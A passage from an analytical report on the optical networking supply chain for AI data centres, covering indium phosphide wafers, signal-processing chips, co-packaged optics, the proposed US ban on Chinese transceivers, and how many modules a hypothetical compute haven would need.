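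American buyers have tied themselves more closely to AXT despite this experience. Wang (2026) reports in *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* that Coherent agreed to prepay $22.3 million for six-inch capacity over three years. Lumentum, which had relied mainly on the two Japanese makers, signed an agreement with AXT that runs to the end of 2031. According to SMM's *Lumentum Commits $87 Million to Secure AXT’s InP Wafer Capacity Through 2031*, Lumentum is liable if it buys less than the yearly minimum, with some exceptions, and AXT is in material breach if it fails to deliver the minimum capacity.

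Neither contract binds the Chinese ministry, which can still delay any shipment from China. Both American companies evidently preferred wafers with a licence risk to no wafers. Fishman warns that the target of gradual pressure adapts at every step, and the contracts suggest that this adaptation is slow when every alternative supplier is full.

### Alternatives and how long they take

Analysts told Creamer Media that a new wafer plant usually takes two to three years to come online. A plant ordered on the day the controls began would therefore open between early 2027 and early 2028. LandMark took a faster route by signing a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026, but a contract only determines who gets the existing wafers. Sumitomo also uses much of its output in its own lasers and modules, so it can sell less to others than its market share suggests.

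Extending an existing plant is quicker. AXT planned to double its late-2025 capacity and passed that goal in August 2026. It budgeted only about $30 million because it already had an empty clean room with power and water. In February it estimated that another doubling in 2027 would cost $100 million to $150 million because it would need new buildings. These sums are small for an industry that spends billions on lasers, so the main limits are time, trained staff and control of crystal growth. A Japanese maker with a spare hall might expand as fast as AXT did.

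Laser makers must also test a new supplier's wafers at length before using them in volume, because hidden crystal faults may only show up as early failures in finished lasers. A source at a Chinese wafer maker told Creamer Media that Coherent and Lumentum are unlikely to switch suppliers easily for this reason.

Coherent said in May 2026 that it would double its "wafer capacity" in Texas that year and more than double it again by the end of 2027. The phrase can mean capacity to grow blank wafers or to turn bought wafers into lasers. The second seems likelier, since Coherent signed a three-year contract with AXT soon afterwards. If so, expanding the Texas plant will increase Coherent's need for wafers from China or Japan.

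Indium metal is available now from outside China, and the US Defense Logistics Agency has asked for proposals to stockpile up to 403 tons of it over three years, according to Reuters. That is nearly two years of American consumption. The stockpile would protect makers of screens, solder and alloys. It would help laser makers only if someone outside China turned the metal into indium phosphide crystals, and the furnaces that do this are already busy.

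Chinese newcomers are expanding fastest. Yunnan Germanium shipped 74% more wafers in 2025 and announced a 189 million yuan ($28 million) project in April 2026 to raise its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year. Global Semi Research estimates AXT's capacity at about 300,000, though the two figures may be for different wafer sizes. Guangdong Xiandao plans to make 40 tonnes of indium phosphide crystal a year. Even if two-thirds of that became waste, the rest would make about a million three-inch wafers, which is as many as some estimates of world demand.

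These plans may fall short, because growing good crystals is harder than buying furnaces. Even if they succeed, foreign buyers would still need Beijing's approval, since the same licence rule covers every wafer that leaves China. Yunnan Germanium and Guangdong Xiandao are seeking export approval, and the source at the Chinese wafer maker expected any shipments abroad to be limited.

A small amount of Chinese output would be enough for a compute haven. An order of 100,000 modules would contain 400,000 CW lasers, which at 600 lasers each would take fewer than 700 three-inch wafers, about a day's shipments from AXT. If Beijing were outside the coalition, Chinese firms could supply the wafers, lasers and modules, and the 2025 rule would not apply because the wafers would never leave China. If Beijing were a member, its officials would do better to watch for the 100,000 modules at the border than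 to look for a day's worth of wafers in a year of domestic sales.

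## Signal chips and co-packaged optics

Two American companies, Marvell and Broadcom, design most of the signal processors (DSPs) in fast optical modules, and no Chinese company yet sells a comparable chip in volume. But a module can work without a DSP over shorter distances, and newer designs that place the optics beside the switch chip don't need one. If those designs spread, much of the control over optics would pass from module makers to switch designers, chip foundries and makers of high-power lasers.

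### Why the DSP uses about half the power

The DSP removes the smearing that a signal picks up in copper. It measures the voltage of each symbol and corrects it with a weighted sum, y = c₀x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …, where x₀ is the symbol's measured voltage, the other x's are the voltages of its neighbours, and the weights c₁, c₂, … set how much of each neighbour the chip subtracts. The DSP keeps adjusting the weights because the smearing varies with temperature and between circuit boards.

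The arithmetic is simple, but a filter with 20 weights needs more than two trillion multiplications a second to keep up with the 106 billion symbols a second of a 200-gigabit lane. A 1.6T module has eight lanes in each direction, so it needs about 34 trillion. The DSP must also convert every voltage to a number before it can start, and correct for how the pulse spreads in the fibre. Tom's Hardware's *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* puts the DSP's power at 6 to 8 watts, out of 14 to 17 for a typical 800G module.

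### Who designs and makes the chips

Marvell has roughly 70% of the market for optical DSPs, according to bepresearch's *The Quiet Architect*. This is one analyst's estimate, and it does not separate 100-gigabit from 200-gigabit lanes, but Liu (2026), in *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028*, also calls Marvell's position dominant. A 70% share would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for DSPs between 4,900 and 5,800, depending on how much of the rest belongs to Broadcom. The laser and wafer markets are much less concentrated.

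Marvell probably leads at 200 gigabits per lane as well, since it started early. It introduced its first 1.6T chip with lanes of that speed in 2023 and a more efficient one, Ara, in 2024. It now ships Ara in large volumes. Broadcom was ahead at 400 gigabits per lane, and began sending customers samples of its DSP in March 2026. Richard Huang, the chief executive of Eoptolink, praised the chip in Broadcom's announcement. Eoptolink, one of China's two leading module makers, is therefore building its next generation around an American chip.

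Both designers depend on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make their chips. 华尔街见闻's *野村光通信电芯片专家会* (2026) summarises a call that the Japanese bank Nomura held with an industry expert in September 2026. The expert said that 800G DSPs use 7- and 5-nanometre processes, which have fairly ample capacity, but 1.6T DSPs need 3-nanometre processes, where capacity is short and yields are low. DSPs compete for that capacity with other advanced chips, including those for AI. Natarajan Ramachandran, a marketing director in the Broadcom division that makes DSPs, said TSMC was "hitting [production capacity] limits", as Jacobs reports in *Broadcom sounds the alarm*.

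| Year | 800G DSPs shipped | 1.6T DSPs wanted | 1.6T DSPs shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 to 26 million | Not given | Just over 3 million |
| 2026 | Nearly 50 million | Over 20 million | 16 to 17 million |
| 2027 | 120 to 150 million | 60 to 70 million | 40 to 50 million |

These estimates come from Nomura's expert, and those for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. The 2027 jump in 800G chips looks high, even though it includes telecoms networks. The 2026 row helps to settle the disagreement between Citigroup's forecast of 22 million 1.6T modules that year and Cignal AI's of more than 10 million. Nearly every such module contains a DSP, so the row's 16 to 17 million is close to an upper limit on the number of modules, and Citigroup's forecast looks more like an estimate of demand than of supply.

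The shortage has held back AOI, a smaller American module maker. Its chief executive, Thompson Lin, estimated in November 2026 that it had $400 million to $450 million of orders for 1.6T modules but might deliver only $50 million to $70 million of them, or 11% to 18%, in the fourth quarter, according to MarketBeat's *What Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Stefan Murry, the finance chief, named DSPs as a significant constraint. Part of the problem was that AOI had not ordered enough chips in time, because a large customer had moved from 800G to 1.6T faster than expected. Murry expected supply to improve substantially in the first quarter of 2027, while Nomura's expert expected no real relief until the second half of that year. Both could be right, because one small buyer can get its chips while the industry as a whole is short.

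The shortage has lengthened waiting times more than it has raised prices. 中财网's *电芯片景气加速供给趋紧 国产替代窗口打开* (2026) cites brokers' reports of a 26 to 28 week wait for an 800G DSP. Nomura's expert put long-term contract prices at $45 to $70 for an 800G DSP and $120 to $150 for a 1.6T one, and said buyers without such contracts paid 10 to 20% more. At $70 plus the 20% premium, DSPs for 100,000 800G modules would cost about $8 million. That order would be only 0.2% of the year's shipments, so it could pass through a distributor unnoticed.

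### How far Chinese designs have got

At least two Chinese companies, Sitrus Technology and Joywell Semi, are developing 800G DSPs, but neither ships them in volume, according to 华尔街见闻. The expert on Nomura's call said newcomers struggle because a first production run on an advanced process is very expensive, the algorithms for cleaning up the signal are difficult, and module makers and their customers test a new DSP together for up to two years. Some second-tier firms can already make an 800G DSP but still cannot win large customers.

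A haven would care less about that last barrier, because it has no approved supplier to prefer. Manufacturing would not necessarily stop a Chinese design either, since Chinese foundries can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines. However, their capacity is limited, and Chinese accelerator designers also want it.

Marvell's planned purchase of Lumentum may give the newcomers an opening. Lumentum sells modules as well as lasers, so the deal would leave Innolight and Eoptolink buying their DSPs from a direct competitor. It should close in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell to buy Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal*. Liu asks whether module makers will move their orders elsewhere before then. Washington would keep its leverage if the orders went to Broadcom, but would lose some if Chinese module makers used the time to qualify a Chinese chip.

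Chinese designers are closer to foreign rivals in two simpler chips, the driver and the transimpedance amplifier, which need only the older 28-nanometre process. Chinese firms mass-produce versions for 100-gigabit lanes and have sent customers samples for 200-gigabit lanes, though Nomura's expert said foreign products were still clearly more stable. These two chips matter most in modules without a DSP.

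### Leaving the DSP out

In linear pluggable optics (LPO), the module keeps its ordinary shape but has no DSP. The driver and the amplifier strengthen the signal without cleaning it up, so they must be linear, meaning they enlarge all four voltage levels in the same proportion. The SerDes, the circuits at the edge of the switch chip that send and receive fast signals, does the clean-up instead. Kohli and Teissier note that the SerDes then has to do more processing, so the switch uses some of the power saved in the module.

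An 800G linear module uses 7 to 8.5 watts, about half the usual figure, according to Tom's Hardware. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) projects savings of 25 to 50%.

LPO is limited by its lack of a DSP. In an ordinary link, the DSP at each end sends on a fresh copy of the signal, so noise from one stretch of the path does not carry over into the next. Without it, noise and smearing from the first circuit board, the fibre and the second circuit board add up, and the receiving switch has to correct for all of it at once. That shortens the link's reach. It also makes it harder to mix brands, because an operator has to check that each combination of switches and modules works together.

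One compromise is Marvell's Ara T, a DSP that cleans only the outgoing signal and leaves the incoming one to the switch. It saves less power than removing the DSP entirely but tolerates more noise.

LPO has fewer drawbacks for a haven than for a cloud company. A haven that buys all its switches and modules from one supplier avoids most of the problems of mixing brands, and a cluster in a single hall has short links. The lower lane speed also helps. Chinese companies already make CW lasers and the drivers and amplifiers for 100-gigabit lanes, so a Chinese module maker could probably build an 800G linear module with eight such lanes and no American chips. The haven would still need switches with a SerDes good enough to make up for the missing DSP.

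### Moving the optics next to the switch chip

Co-packaged optics (CPO) put the optical engine, which converts between electrical signals and light, on the same base as the switch chip, inside one package. This cuts the electrical path between them to a few millimetres. The signal arrives strong enough that the engine needs no DSP, and the SerDes can use less power to send it.

In near-packaged optics (NPO), the engine sits beside the switch chip on its own base and plugs into the board through a socket. The electrical path is a little longer than in CPO but still short enough not to need a DSP.

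Broadcom says its co-packaged switches cut optics power by 70%, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia reports the same saving, from about 30 watts to 9 for a 1.6T link. Huawei (2026) reports a cut of about 66% for its near-packaged engine, which would leave 5 to 6 watts per 800 gigabits if the comparison is with a typical module.

| Design | Position of the optics | Power per 800 gigabits | If an optical engine fails |
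|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in module with DSP | Front panel | 14 to 17 W | Swap the module |
| Linear plug-in module | Front panel | 7 to 8.5 W | Swap the module |
| Near-packaged | Socket beside the switch chip | 5 to 6 W | Swap the engine |
| Co-packaged | Inside the switch chip's package | About 4.5 W | Scrap the package if the engine is soldered |

Sellers of co-packaged optics (CPO) compare it with modules that have a DSP. The advantage is smaller over linear modules (LPO), and *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* finds no substantial difference between LPO and a common form of CPO when it includes the power of the SerDes in the host chip. Space is a stronger argument for moving the optics. A plug-in module takes up more than 20 square centimetres, which limits how many fit on a front panel.

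### Repairs and yield

A technician can replace a faulty plug-in module in minutes, which Huang and colleagues count among the main advantages of the plug-in design. A soldered co-packaged engine cannot be removed, because that would mean heating the package to between 220 and 260°C within millimetres of the switch chip, which would ruin the alignment of the fibres. One failed engine can therefore mean scrapping the switch chip and every other engine in the package.

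The same problem arises in the factory. A June 2026 note by SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the *CPO Book* by Patel and colleagues, considers a package with 32 engines, according to Tom's Hardware. If each engine attaches correctly 95% of the time, all 32 do so only 19% of the time. Global Semi Research replied that this treats an early yield as permanent and ignores both testing before assembly and the spare engines in Nvidia's design. The reply is persuasive, because at 99% per engine, 72% of packages would be good. Even at 95%, 79% would pass if a package could tolerate two dead engines. The true yields are secret, but a slightly higher yield or a few spare engines would change the result greatly.

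Lasers fail more often than any other optical part, so both designs usually keep them out of the package. The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), an industry group, published a standard in 2023 for a laser module that plugs into the front panel and sends steady light to the engines through fibre. A technician can swap the module while the switch is running.

Field data on the reliability of co-packaged optics are encouraging but limited. Meta presented data in March 2026 suggesting that co-packaged optics can fail less often than plug-in modules. Broadcom reported more than a million 400-gigabit port-hours in Meta's tests with no brief link dropouts, equivalent to 1,000 ports running for about six weeks. By a standard statistical rule, that result is still consistent with a rate of up to three dropouts per million port-hours. In a cluster with 100,000 ports, that rate would mean about seven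 interruptions a day.

### What Nvidia and Broadcom have shipped

Broadcom started first, and its 51.2-terabit-per-second Bailly switch has been in production at its partner Micas Networks since 2024. In October 2025, Broadcom began delivering Bailly's successor, the 102.4-terabit Tomahawk 6 Davisson, which has the capacity of 64 plug-in 1.6T modules. In March 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced a 3.2-terabit near-packaged engine for customers who do not want soldered parts.

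Nvidia's Quantum-X Photonics switch for InfiniBand networks went into production use in 2026. It has 144 ports of 800 gigabits, served by 18 optical engines and 18 removable laser modules. Its Ethernet counterpart, Spectrum-X Photonics, has up to 512 ports of the same speed. By July some of Nvidia's partners had received it, while Bailly was still shipping in small numbers, according to a TrendForce report summarised in 聯合新聞網's *華星光、上詮迎CPO商機*. 聯合新聞網's *大陸光通信產業鏈訂單滿手 能見度持續到2028年* reports that Nvidia announced full production of the Ethernet switch in August.

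Nvidia calls these switches co-packaged, but Tom's Hardware reports that the engines on the InfiniBand model sit on detachable assemblies. A technician can unbolt them, much as with near-packaged optics, which allows some repair. Co-packaged and near-packaged optics are therefore labels for a range of designs.

### How fast they might spread

The industry shipped fewer than a million co-packaged and near-packaged ports in 2025, compared with more than 42 million fast plug-in modules, according to the research firm LightCounting. The firm expects shipments of these ports to pass 100 million a year within five years. Its chief executive, Vladimir Kozlov, gave that forecast in a press release for a group of companies that promote the new designs, so it is probably too high.

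Even so, plug-in modules would not become rare. If makers ship 160 to 200 million DSPs in 2027, as Nomura's expert forecasts, nearly as many plug-in modules will follow. If module shipments then held steady until about 2031, 100 million ports of the newer kinds would be between a third and two-fifths of the total.

Forecasters disagree more about timing. SemiAnalysis said in June that co-packaged optics for the networks between racks would arrive in large volumes in 2027, with full-scale production in 2028 or 2029. It regards near-packaged optics (NPO) as the interim design. Innolight told investors in July that two influential customers would start buying NPO products in bulk in the second half of 2027, with larger volumes in 2028, according to 第一财经's *中际旭创：2027年期间有望陆续完成NPO产品导入* (2026).

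Innolight expects much of that demand to come from inside the rack, or from groups of racks that work as one large machine, where optics would mostly replace copper cables. According to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*, LightCounting sees the most room for surprise there and says co-packaged optics inside these machines could beat its forecast between 2028 and 2031. Chinese module makers could therefore lose share of the whole optical market while selling more modules every year.

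### Who would gain control

A cloud company that buys a switch with plug-in ports can fill them with modules from Innolight, Coherent or any other supplier it has approved. A co-packaged switch arrives with its optics inside, so the switch designer chooses the supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the 800G modules in Nvidia's clusters, so every co-packaged switch Nvidia sells takes business from them. The server end of a link still needs a module, unless the optics move into the server as well.

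Few of the companies that would benefit from co-packaged optics are Chinese. Nvidia and Broadcom would control the design. TSMC would control much of the manufacturing through COUPE, a process that stacks an electronic chip on a photonic one. Nvidia developed its Ethernet switch with TSMC and uses COUPE. TrendForce warns that COUPE competes with AI chips for packaging capacity, and that only a few suppliers can make optical engines in volume.

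Makers of high-power lasers, most obviously Lumentum and Coherent, would also gain, since one external laser module has to light many lanes. Nvidia has already invested in both companies. *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026) reports that their indium phosphide capacity was still short in July 2026, as demand for co-packaged optics soared. Nvidia has also invested $2 billion in Marvell, according to Mint's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal*. If the acquisition closes, Nvidia will hold a stake in the combined company as well as in Coherent.

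A coalition of the United States, Taiwan and Japan would find this arrangement much easier to police than today's module trade, because it would deal with a few large firms and the goods would be expensive switches rather than millions of small modules. Beijing would lose some of its ability to disrupt American clusters by withholding modules. But it would keep its hold on wafers, and that hold could become more valuable because high-power lasers are large chips that each use more indium phosphide.

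The coalition would gain little leverage over a haven while plug-in modules remain on sale, because a haven doesn't need the most efficient network and could pay for the extra electricity that older modules use.

### China's near-packaged alternative

Chinese companies have not accepted that the optics must move into another company's package. IPEC (2026), an industry standards group, reports that at a standards meeting it co-hosted in Shenzhen in September 2026, Zhao Wenyu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, criticised co-packaged optics for their closed supply chain and difficult maintenance. Zhao expected large AI machines to favour near-packaged optics in the near term. This would suit Chinese industry, since module makers can still sell a socketed engine as a separate product. American firms also have reasons to like it. In March,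 Ciena, Coherent, Marvell and Molex joined TeraHop, Innolight's overseas arm, and others to define a common socket for near-packaged and co-packaged optics.

In November 2026, Innolight began pilot production of a near-packaged engine with the Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor at Tower's California plant, according to DIGITIMES's *Innolight starts US NPO pilot production with Tower for AI optical interconnects* (2026). This keeps Innolight in the market but makes it depend on a factory subject to American law. Eoptolink (2026) launched a 6.4-terabit engine in March with 32 lanes of 200 gigabits. Accelink and HG Genuine showed engines of the same capacity at a Shenzhen fair in September, though most near-packaged and co-packaged products there were still prototypes, according to 聯合新聞網's *深圳光博會驚艷…1.6T躍主角 產業鏈新一輪產品迭代來了*.

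Huawei has gone furthest. Its Hi-ONE engine carries 7.2 terabits per second over 36 channels, has built-in lasers and uses no DSP. Huawei says it is mass-producing the engine for its Ascend 960 SuperPoD, a machine that links many Huawei accelerators, and that the engine removes the need for 48,000 800G modules in each machine. The built-in lasers are a risk, because if one fails, the whole engine has to be replaced.

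A haven that bought such a machine would get its accelerators, switches and most of its optics from a single Chinese seller, with no Marvell or Broadcom DSPs in those links, so an American embargo on DSPs would not affect the purchase. Beijing could still stop it at the border, where a shipment of whole racks is much easier to find than a box of modules.

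## The proposed US ban on Chinese modules

American cloud companies are the most important customers of China's leading module makers. In 2026 the Trump administration began drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese modules, on the grounds that Beijing could use them to harm American data centres. The ban would work through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, which must authorise nearly every electronic device before it can be sold in the United States. By early December 2026 the FCC had not issued the ban.

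The ban would stop US purchases of Chinese modules. Over time it would make the United States less dependent on Innolight and Eoptolink, but both firms could still sell to everyone else, including a compute haven. Withholding modules from a haven would require restrictions on sales, which take different laws and the cooperation of different governments.

### The Pentagon list and the component rules

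In 2026 the Pentagon added Innolight to its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Quinn describes the restrictions as narrow and binding only on the Pentagon, so Google and Microsoft can still buy from Innolight.

The FCC's Covered List is a broader instrument, a register of communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The FCC refuses to authorise new devices on the list, so nobody may import or sell them. The list began with named firms such as Huawei. Since December 2025 it has also covered whole categories of foreign-made goods, so far drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The FCC can add equipment only after Congress or a designated security body has found it dangerous.

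On 22 July the FCC extended the restrictions to components. Until then, a listed firm could not get its own products authorised, but most of its chips could still enter the country inside another company's product. The FCC's order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), closes that route for "logic-bearing" parts, which use digital techniques and run on timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. These include optical transceivers but not resistors or metal housings. The rules took effect on 13 October, and within two weeks the FCC had barred two products that contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon.

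The component rules barely affect the module trade, because neither Innolight nor Eoptolink is on the Covered List. The rules also leave existing authorisations in place. In September, iNews24's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (2026) reported industry relief that the final rules had left out Chinese transceivers. The relief was premature, because officials were drafting the transceiver ban as a separate measure.

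### The draft ban

Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported the plan on 4 August, citing four people familiar with it. Officials hoped to publish the ban and bring it into force before the end of the year. Innolight's shares fell 10% that week and Coherent's rose 17%, according to Quinn. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) put the sell-off across Chinese optical suppliers as a group at US$19.1 billion. Investors seemed to expect American makers to take over the orders, although that would take at least a year or two.

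Chinese suppliers kept investing. In November the laser maker Yuanjie received a single order worth 1.74 billion yuan (about $240 million), more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It then announced its fourth expansion of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產*.

On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that represents both cloud companies and optics makers, asked the FCC not to list transceivers or any foreign company that makes them. It warned that supply disruptions would slow data centre construction. Quinn found that no individual cloud company, switch maker or optics firm had filed comments about transceivers with the FCC by 21 September.

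Microsoft lobbied the White House against the ban, meeting officials from its science office and the National Security Council, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco joined the effort, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The executives said American firms might need up to a decade to comply. They had an incentive to give a long estimate, and a ban on new models would let them keep buying existing ones while other makers expanded. But even a much shorter transition would cover several generations of AI hardware.

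Despite the lobbying, the measure was still moving forward in mid-November but could be shelved, according to AsiaOne. The outlet attributed some of the measure's momentum to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive that revived calls for a harder line on Chinese technology. About two weeks later, 聯合新聞網 reported that the government was still drafting the measure and had not announced a listing.

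### What a ban would cover

The government could list the Chinese firms by name or list transceivers as a category. Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) predicts a category listing based on where the modules are produced. Under the FCC's precedents for drones and routers, a product is foreign if it is made outside the United States or if most of its content is not American. The same test would cover the modules that Fabrinet builds in Thailand for American companies, as well as those from Innolight's Thai plants. A ban aimed at China could therefore block some of the modules meant to replace Chinese ones.

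Producers could ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for conditional approval, but they would have to commit to moving production to the United States. The government has not yet settled what counts as a Chinese company or a new model, according to Tom's Hardware, so it may also choose a narrower test than in its earlier listings.

A ban that named Innolight and Eoptolink would spare Fabrinet. It would also trigger the July component rules, so the FCC could refuse a new switch that contained either company's optical engines. Those rules do not apply to categories listed by place of production, so a category ban might not cover near-packaged and co-packaged optics, which the switch maker builds into the switch.

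Either version would work slowly. Mondaq's *FCC “Covered List”监管升级* (2026) explains that makers normally get authorisation for a model before they ship it in volume, so most current orders could go ahead. The ban would first affect products still in development, such as 1.6T modules with 400-gigabit lanes.

The ban could affect existing models sooner if their makers had to change them, for example by switching suppliers during a laser shortage. FCC rules forbid any modification that would turn an authorised device into a covered one. In 2026 the FCC gave some router makers with a similar problem one-year waivers to change hardware because parts were scarce.

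### The security case

The administration wants to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service. The FCC's July order contains the fullest official argument, though it covers components in general.

A module contains a controller that runs its own firmware, beneath the switch's operating system. Someone who designs or makes one of its chips could add a hidden function. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the FCC that a single person anywhere in the design or fabrication chain could introduce such a flaw. A trusted brand therefore does not guarantee that a module is safe. Antivirus software and firewalls do not inspect silicon, and a patch cannot remove a malicious circuit. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, listed optical transceivers among the parts an attacker could exploit and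 considered the risks especially serious in data centres.

Industry groups replied that many components cannot see or redirect traffic. The FCC rejected this as a reason to exempt them, because hidden logic in such a component could lie dormant for years and then disrupt communications, for example with a power spike. It cited AcidRain, malware that wiped modems in Europe in 2022. Under the law, a device that would let someone disrupt a network remotely can qualify for the Covered List even if it cannot be used for spying.

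Disruption would be especially harmful in an AI cluster because each training step waits for the slowest link, so a few bad modules could delay thousands of accelerators. The largest makers also have modules in many clusters. If the failures came at irregular intervals, operators might mistake them for ordinary faults and keep installing the same model.

The government could also justify a listing without claiming that any module is malicious. According to Mondaq, the decisions on routers, inverters and robots relied partly on the danger of concentrated foreign supply.

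### What a malicious module could do

Data theft is the weakest of the three accusations. Quinn reports that large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the module, and Microsoft says it does so by default throughout Azure. The FCC warns that a compromised chip can undermine encryption, but this mainly applies to chips that handle the keys, which a module receiving encrypted traffic does not need.

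Microsoft's assurance does not prove that every operator encrypts the traffic between accelerators in the same hall. Even without encryption, stealing data through a module would be very difficult. A module has very little memory for a stream of up to 1.6 terabits a second, and the research firm Cignal AI points out that it has no external management connection.

Malware is slightly more plausible, because a switch reads data from the module's memory, and a malicious module could try to exploit a flaw in the software that reads that data. Quinn found no documented case of this with transceivers, and the operator could fix the flaw once it was known.

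The plausible harm is disruption, because every bit on the link passes through the module, which could corrupt or drop it. Security researchers showed in a 2013 simulation that a subtle malicious change to a chip was feasible. A later team built a working chip containing a malicious change that testers would be extremely unlikely to trigger. But nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware. When Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had put chips on Supermicro's server boards, Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it.

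The lack of an outside connection also makes sabotage hard to time. The attacker would have to build in a trigger, such as an unusual temperature, or hide one in a firmware update that the operator installs. The first clear case of sabotage would probably end the manufacturer's sales to foreign cloud companies. Technicians can swap a plug-in module in minutes, so the damage would depend mostly on whether the operator had spares from another manufacturer.

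Beijing could cause a similar shortage of modules without hidden circuits, simply by stopping exports. Dependence on China is therefore a stronger argument for the ban than sabotage, and by that argument an American company's modules from Thailand are much less worrying than Innolight's. The ban is also poorly suited to preventing sabotage. Modules already in use would stay in place, and a module with mostly American content could still contain a cheap Chinese controller if the controller's maker was not on the Covered List.

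### Refusing to buy and refusing to sell

American measures of both kinds were in force or under discussion in late 2026.

| Measure | Kind | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H listing of Innolight | Refusal to buy | Restricts the Pentagon's own dealings | In force |
| FCC component rules | Refusal to buy | Keep out new devices with smart parts from listed firms | In force since 13 October |
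| Draft transceiver ban | Refusal to buy | Would keep out new Chinese models | Not issued |
| Export controls on AI accelerators | Refusal to sell | Require licences for sales to certain countries and buyers | Tightened on 19 November |

An import ban is easier to enforce than an export ban. The importers are large American companies that need the regulator's approval, and the goods have to cross the American border. A country that bans exports has to control what happens to the goods after they leave, including resale through third countries.

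The controls on accelerators show how many rules this requires. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, American rules cover advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD wherever they are made. Since 19 November, sellers have also needed licences to ship high-end accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The Commerce Department can put suspect buyers on its Entity List, and it normally refuses licences for sales to them. It listed Megaspeed and six affiliated entities over fears that they were diverting accelerators to China.

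A similar rule for modules might require a licence for any module that contains an American DSP, even if Innolight assembled it in Thailand. The reported draft contains no such rule. The FCC decides which devices may enter the American market and has no authority over a sale from a Thai factory to a haven.

The import ban might make it easier for a haven to buy modules. Innolight earned 57% of its 2025 revenue in the United States. If American customers bought a similar share of its modules, they would account for about 23 million of the 39.6 million it can make each year. As old models went out of production, Innolight would need other buyers for that capacity, and a haven's order for 100,000 modules would fill less than half a percent of it.

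Washington would also lose influence over Innolight. The company now has good reason to accept American conditions on where its modules go, because it could otherwise lose its largest market. Once the ban had closed that market to its new models, this threat would be much weaker.

A refusal to buy can still put pressure on a country that depends on its exports. The proposed ban could hurt Chinese module makers, but not a haven, which is trying to buy modules.

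### How hard a coalition could press China

If Beijing did not want to withhold modules from a haven, the rest of a coalition would have to persuade it. The United States could threaten to cut off trade in modules, but carrying out the threat would hurt the United States itself, because a missing module can disconnect a far more expensive accelerator from the other racks. Refusing to sell lasers or DSPs to Innolight would have much the same effect as refusing to buy its modules.

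The FCC has restricted Chinese products, but it has also made exceptions. Besides granting the waivers for hardware changes, it exempted some drones until 2028 and took certain routers from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon off the Covered List after decisions by the Pentagon. A transceiver ban would probably need more exemptions than these, because AI companies have fewer alternatives and much more money at stake.

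China can also retaliate faster than the ban would take effect. The ban would affect Innolight only as its models changed, while China's 2025 licence rule stopped AXT's exports on the day it was issued. The American companies warned officials that Beijing might stop exporting indium phosphide. That would hurt the American module makers the ban is meant to help, since many of their lasers are made on wafers from China. Moving module assembly to the United States would not reduce the number of wafers laser makers need.

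China has not said how it would respond, but its embassy in Washington promised to do "what is necessary" to defend Chinese companies. The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures over a smaller step, the FCC's 19 November vote to stop several Chinese telecoms companies from obtaining American phone numbers directly, according to BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers* (2026).

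Retaliation would hurt China too, because Innolight and Eoptolink need foreign lasers and customers. Both sides therefore have reasons to limit the dispute, so the coalition could still make modest requests. Beijing would lose very little by blocking sales to one small haven, and the coalition might get it to do so through ordinary bargaining. If Beijing saw a strategic interest in supplying the haven, the coalition would need a much stronger threat, and the United States could not safely make one until it had other sources of both modules and wafers.

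## How many modules a haven would need, and how it could manage with fewer

A large compute haven with 100,000 accelerators would need about 600,000 fast modules for a full-speed network, roughly 1.4% of what makers shipped worldwide in 2025. It could manage with a third of that number and probably lose only a few per cent of its training speed. If its supply were cut off, a modest stock of spares would probably keep the network running for years.

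These module totals are calculations, not published figures. They come from a formula that closely matches the parts lists of real clusters.

### Counting the modules

Each accelerator connects to a first tier of switches, which connects to a second tier. In larger clusters, the second tier connects to a third. A network is non-blocking if all the accelerators can send at full speed at the same time, whichever accelerators they are sending to. Each layer of links must then have enough capacity to carry the combined full-speed traffic of all the accelerators.

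A network with t tiers of switches has t layers of links, counting the one between the accelerators and the first tier. If each accelerator has network bandwidth b and each module carries bandwidth m, every accelerator accounts for b/m links in each layer. An optical link has a module at both ends, so:

modules per accelerator = 2 × t × (b/m)

With 800 gigabits per second per accelerator and 800G modules, b/m is 1. A two-tier network therefore needs four modules per accelerator, and a three-tier network needs six.

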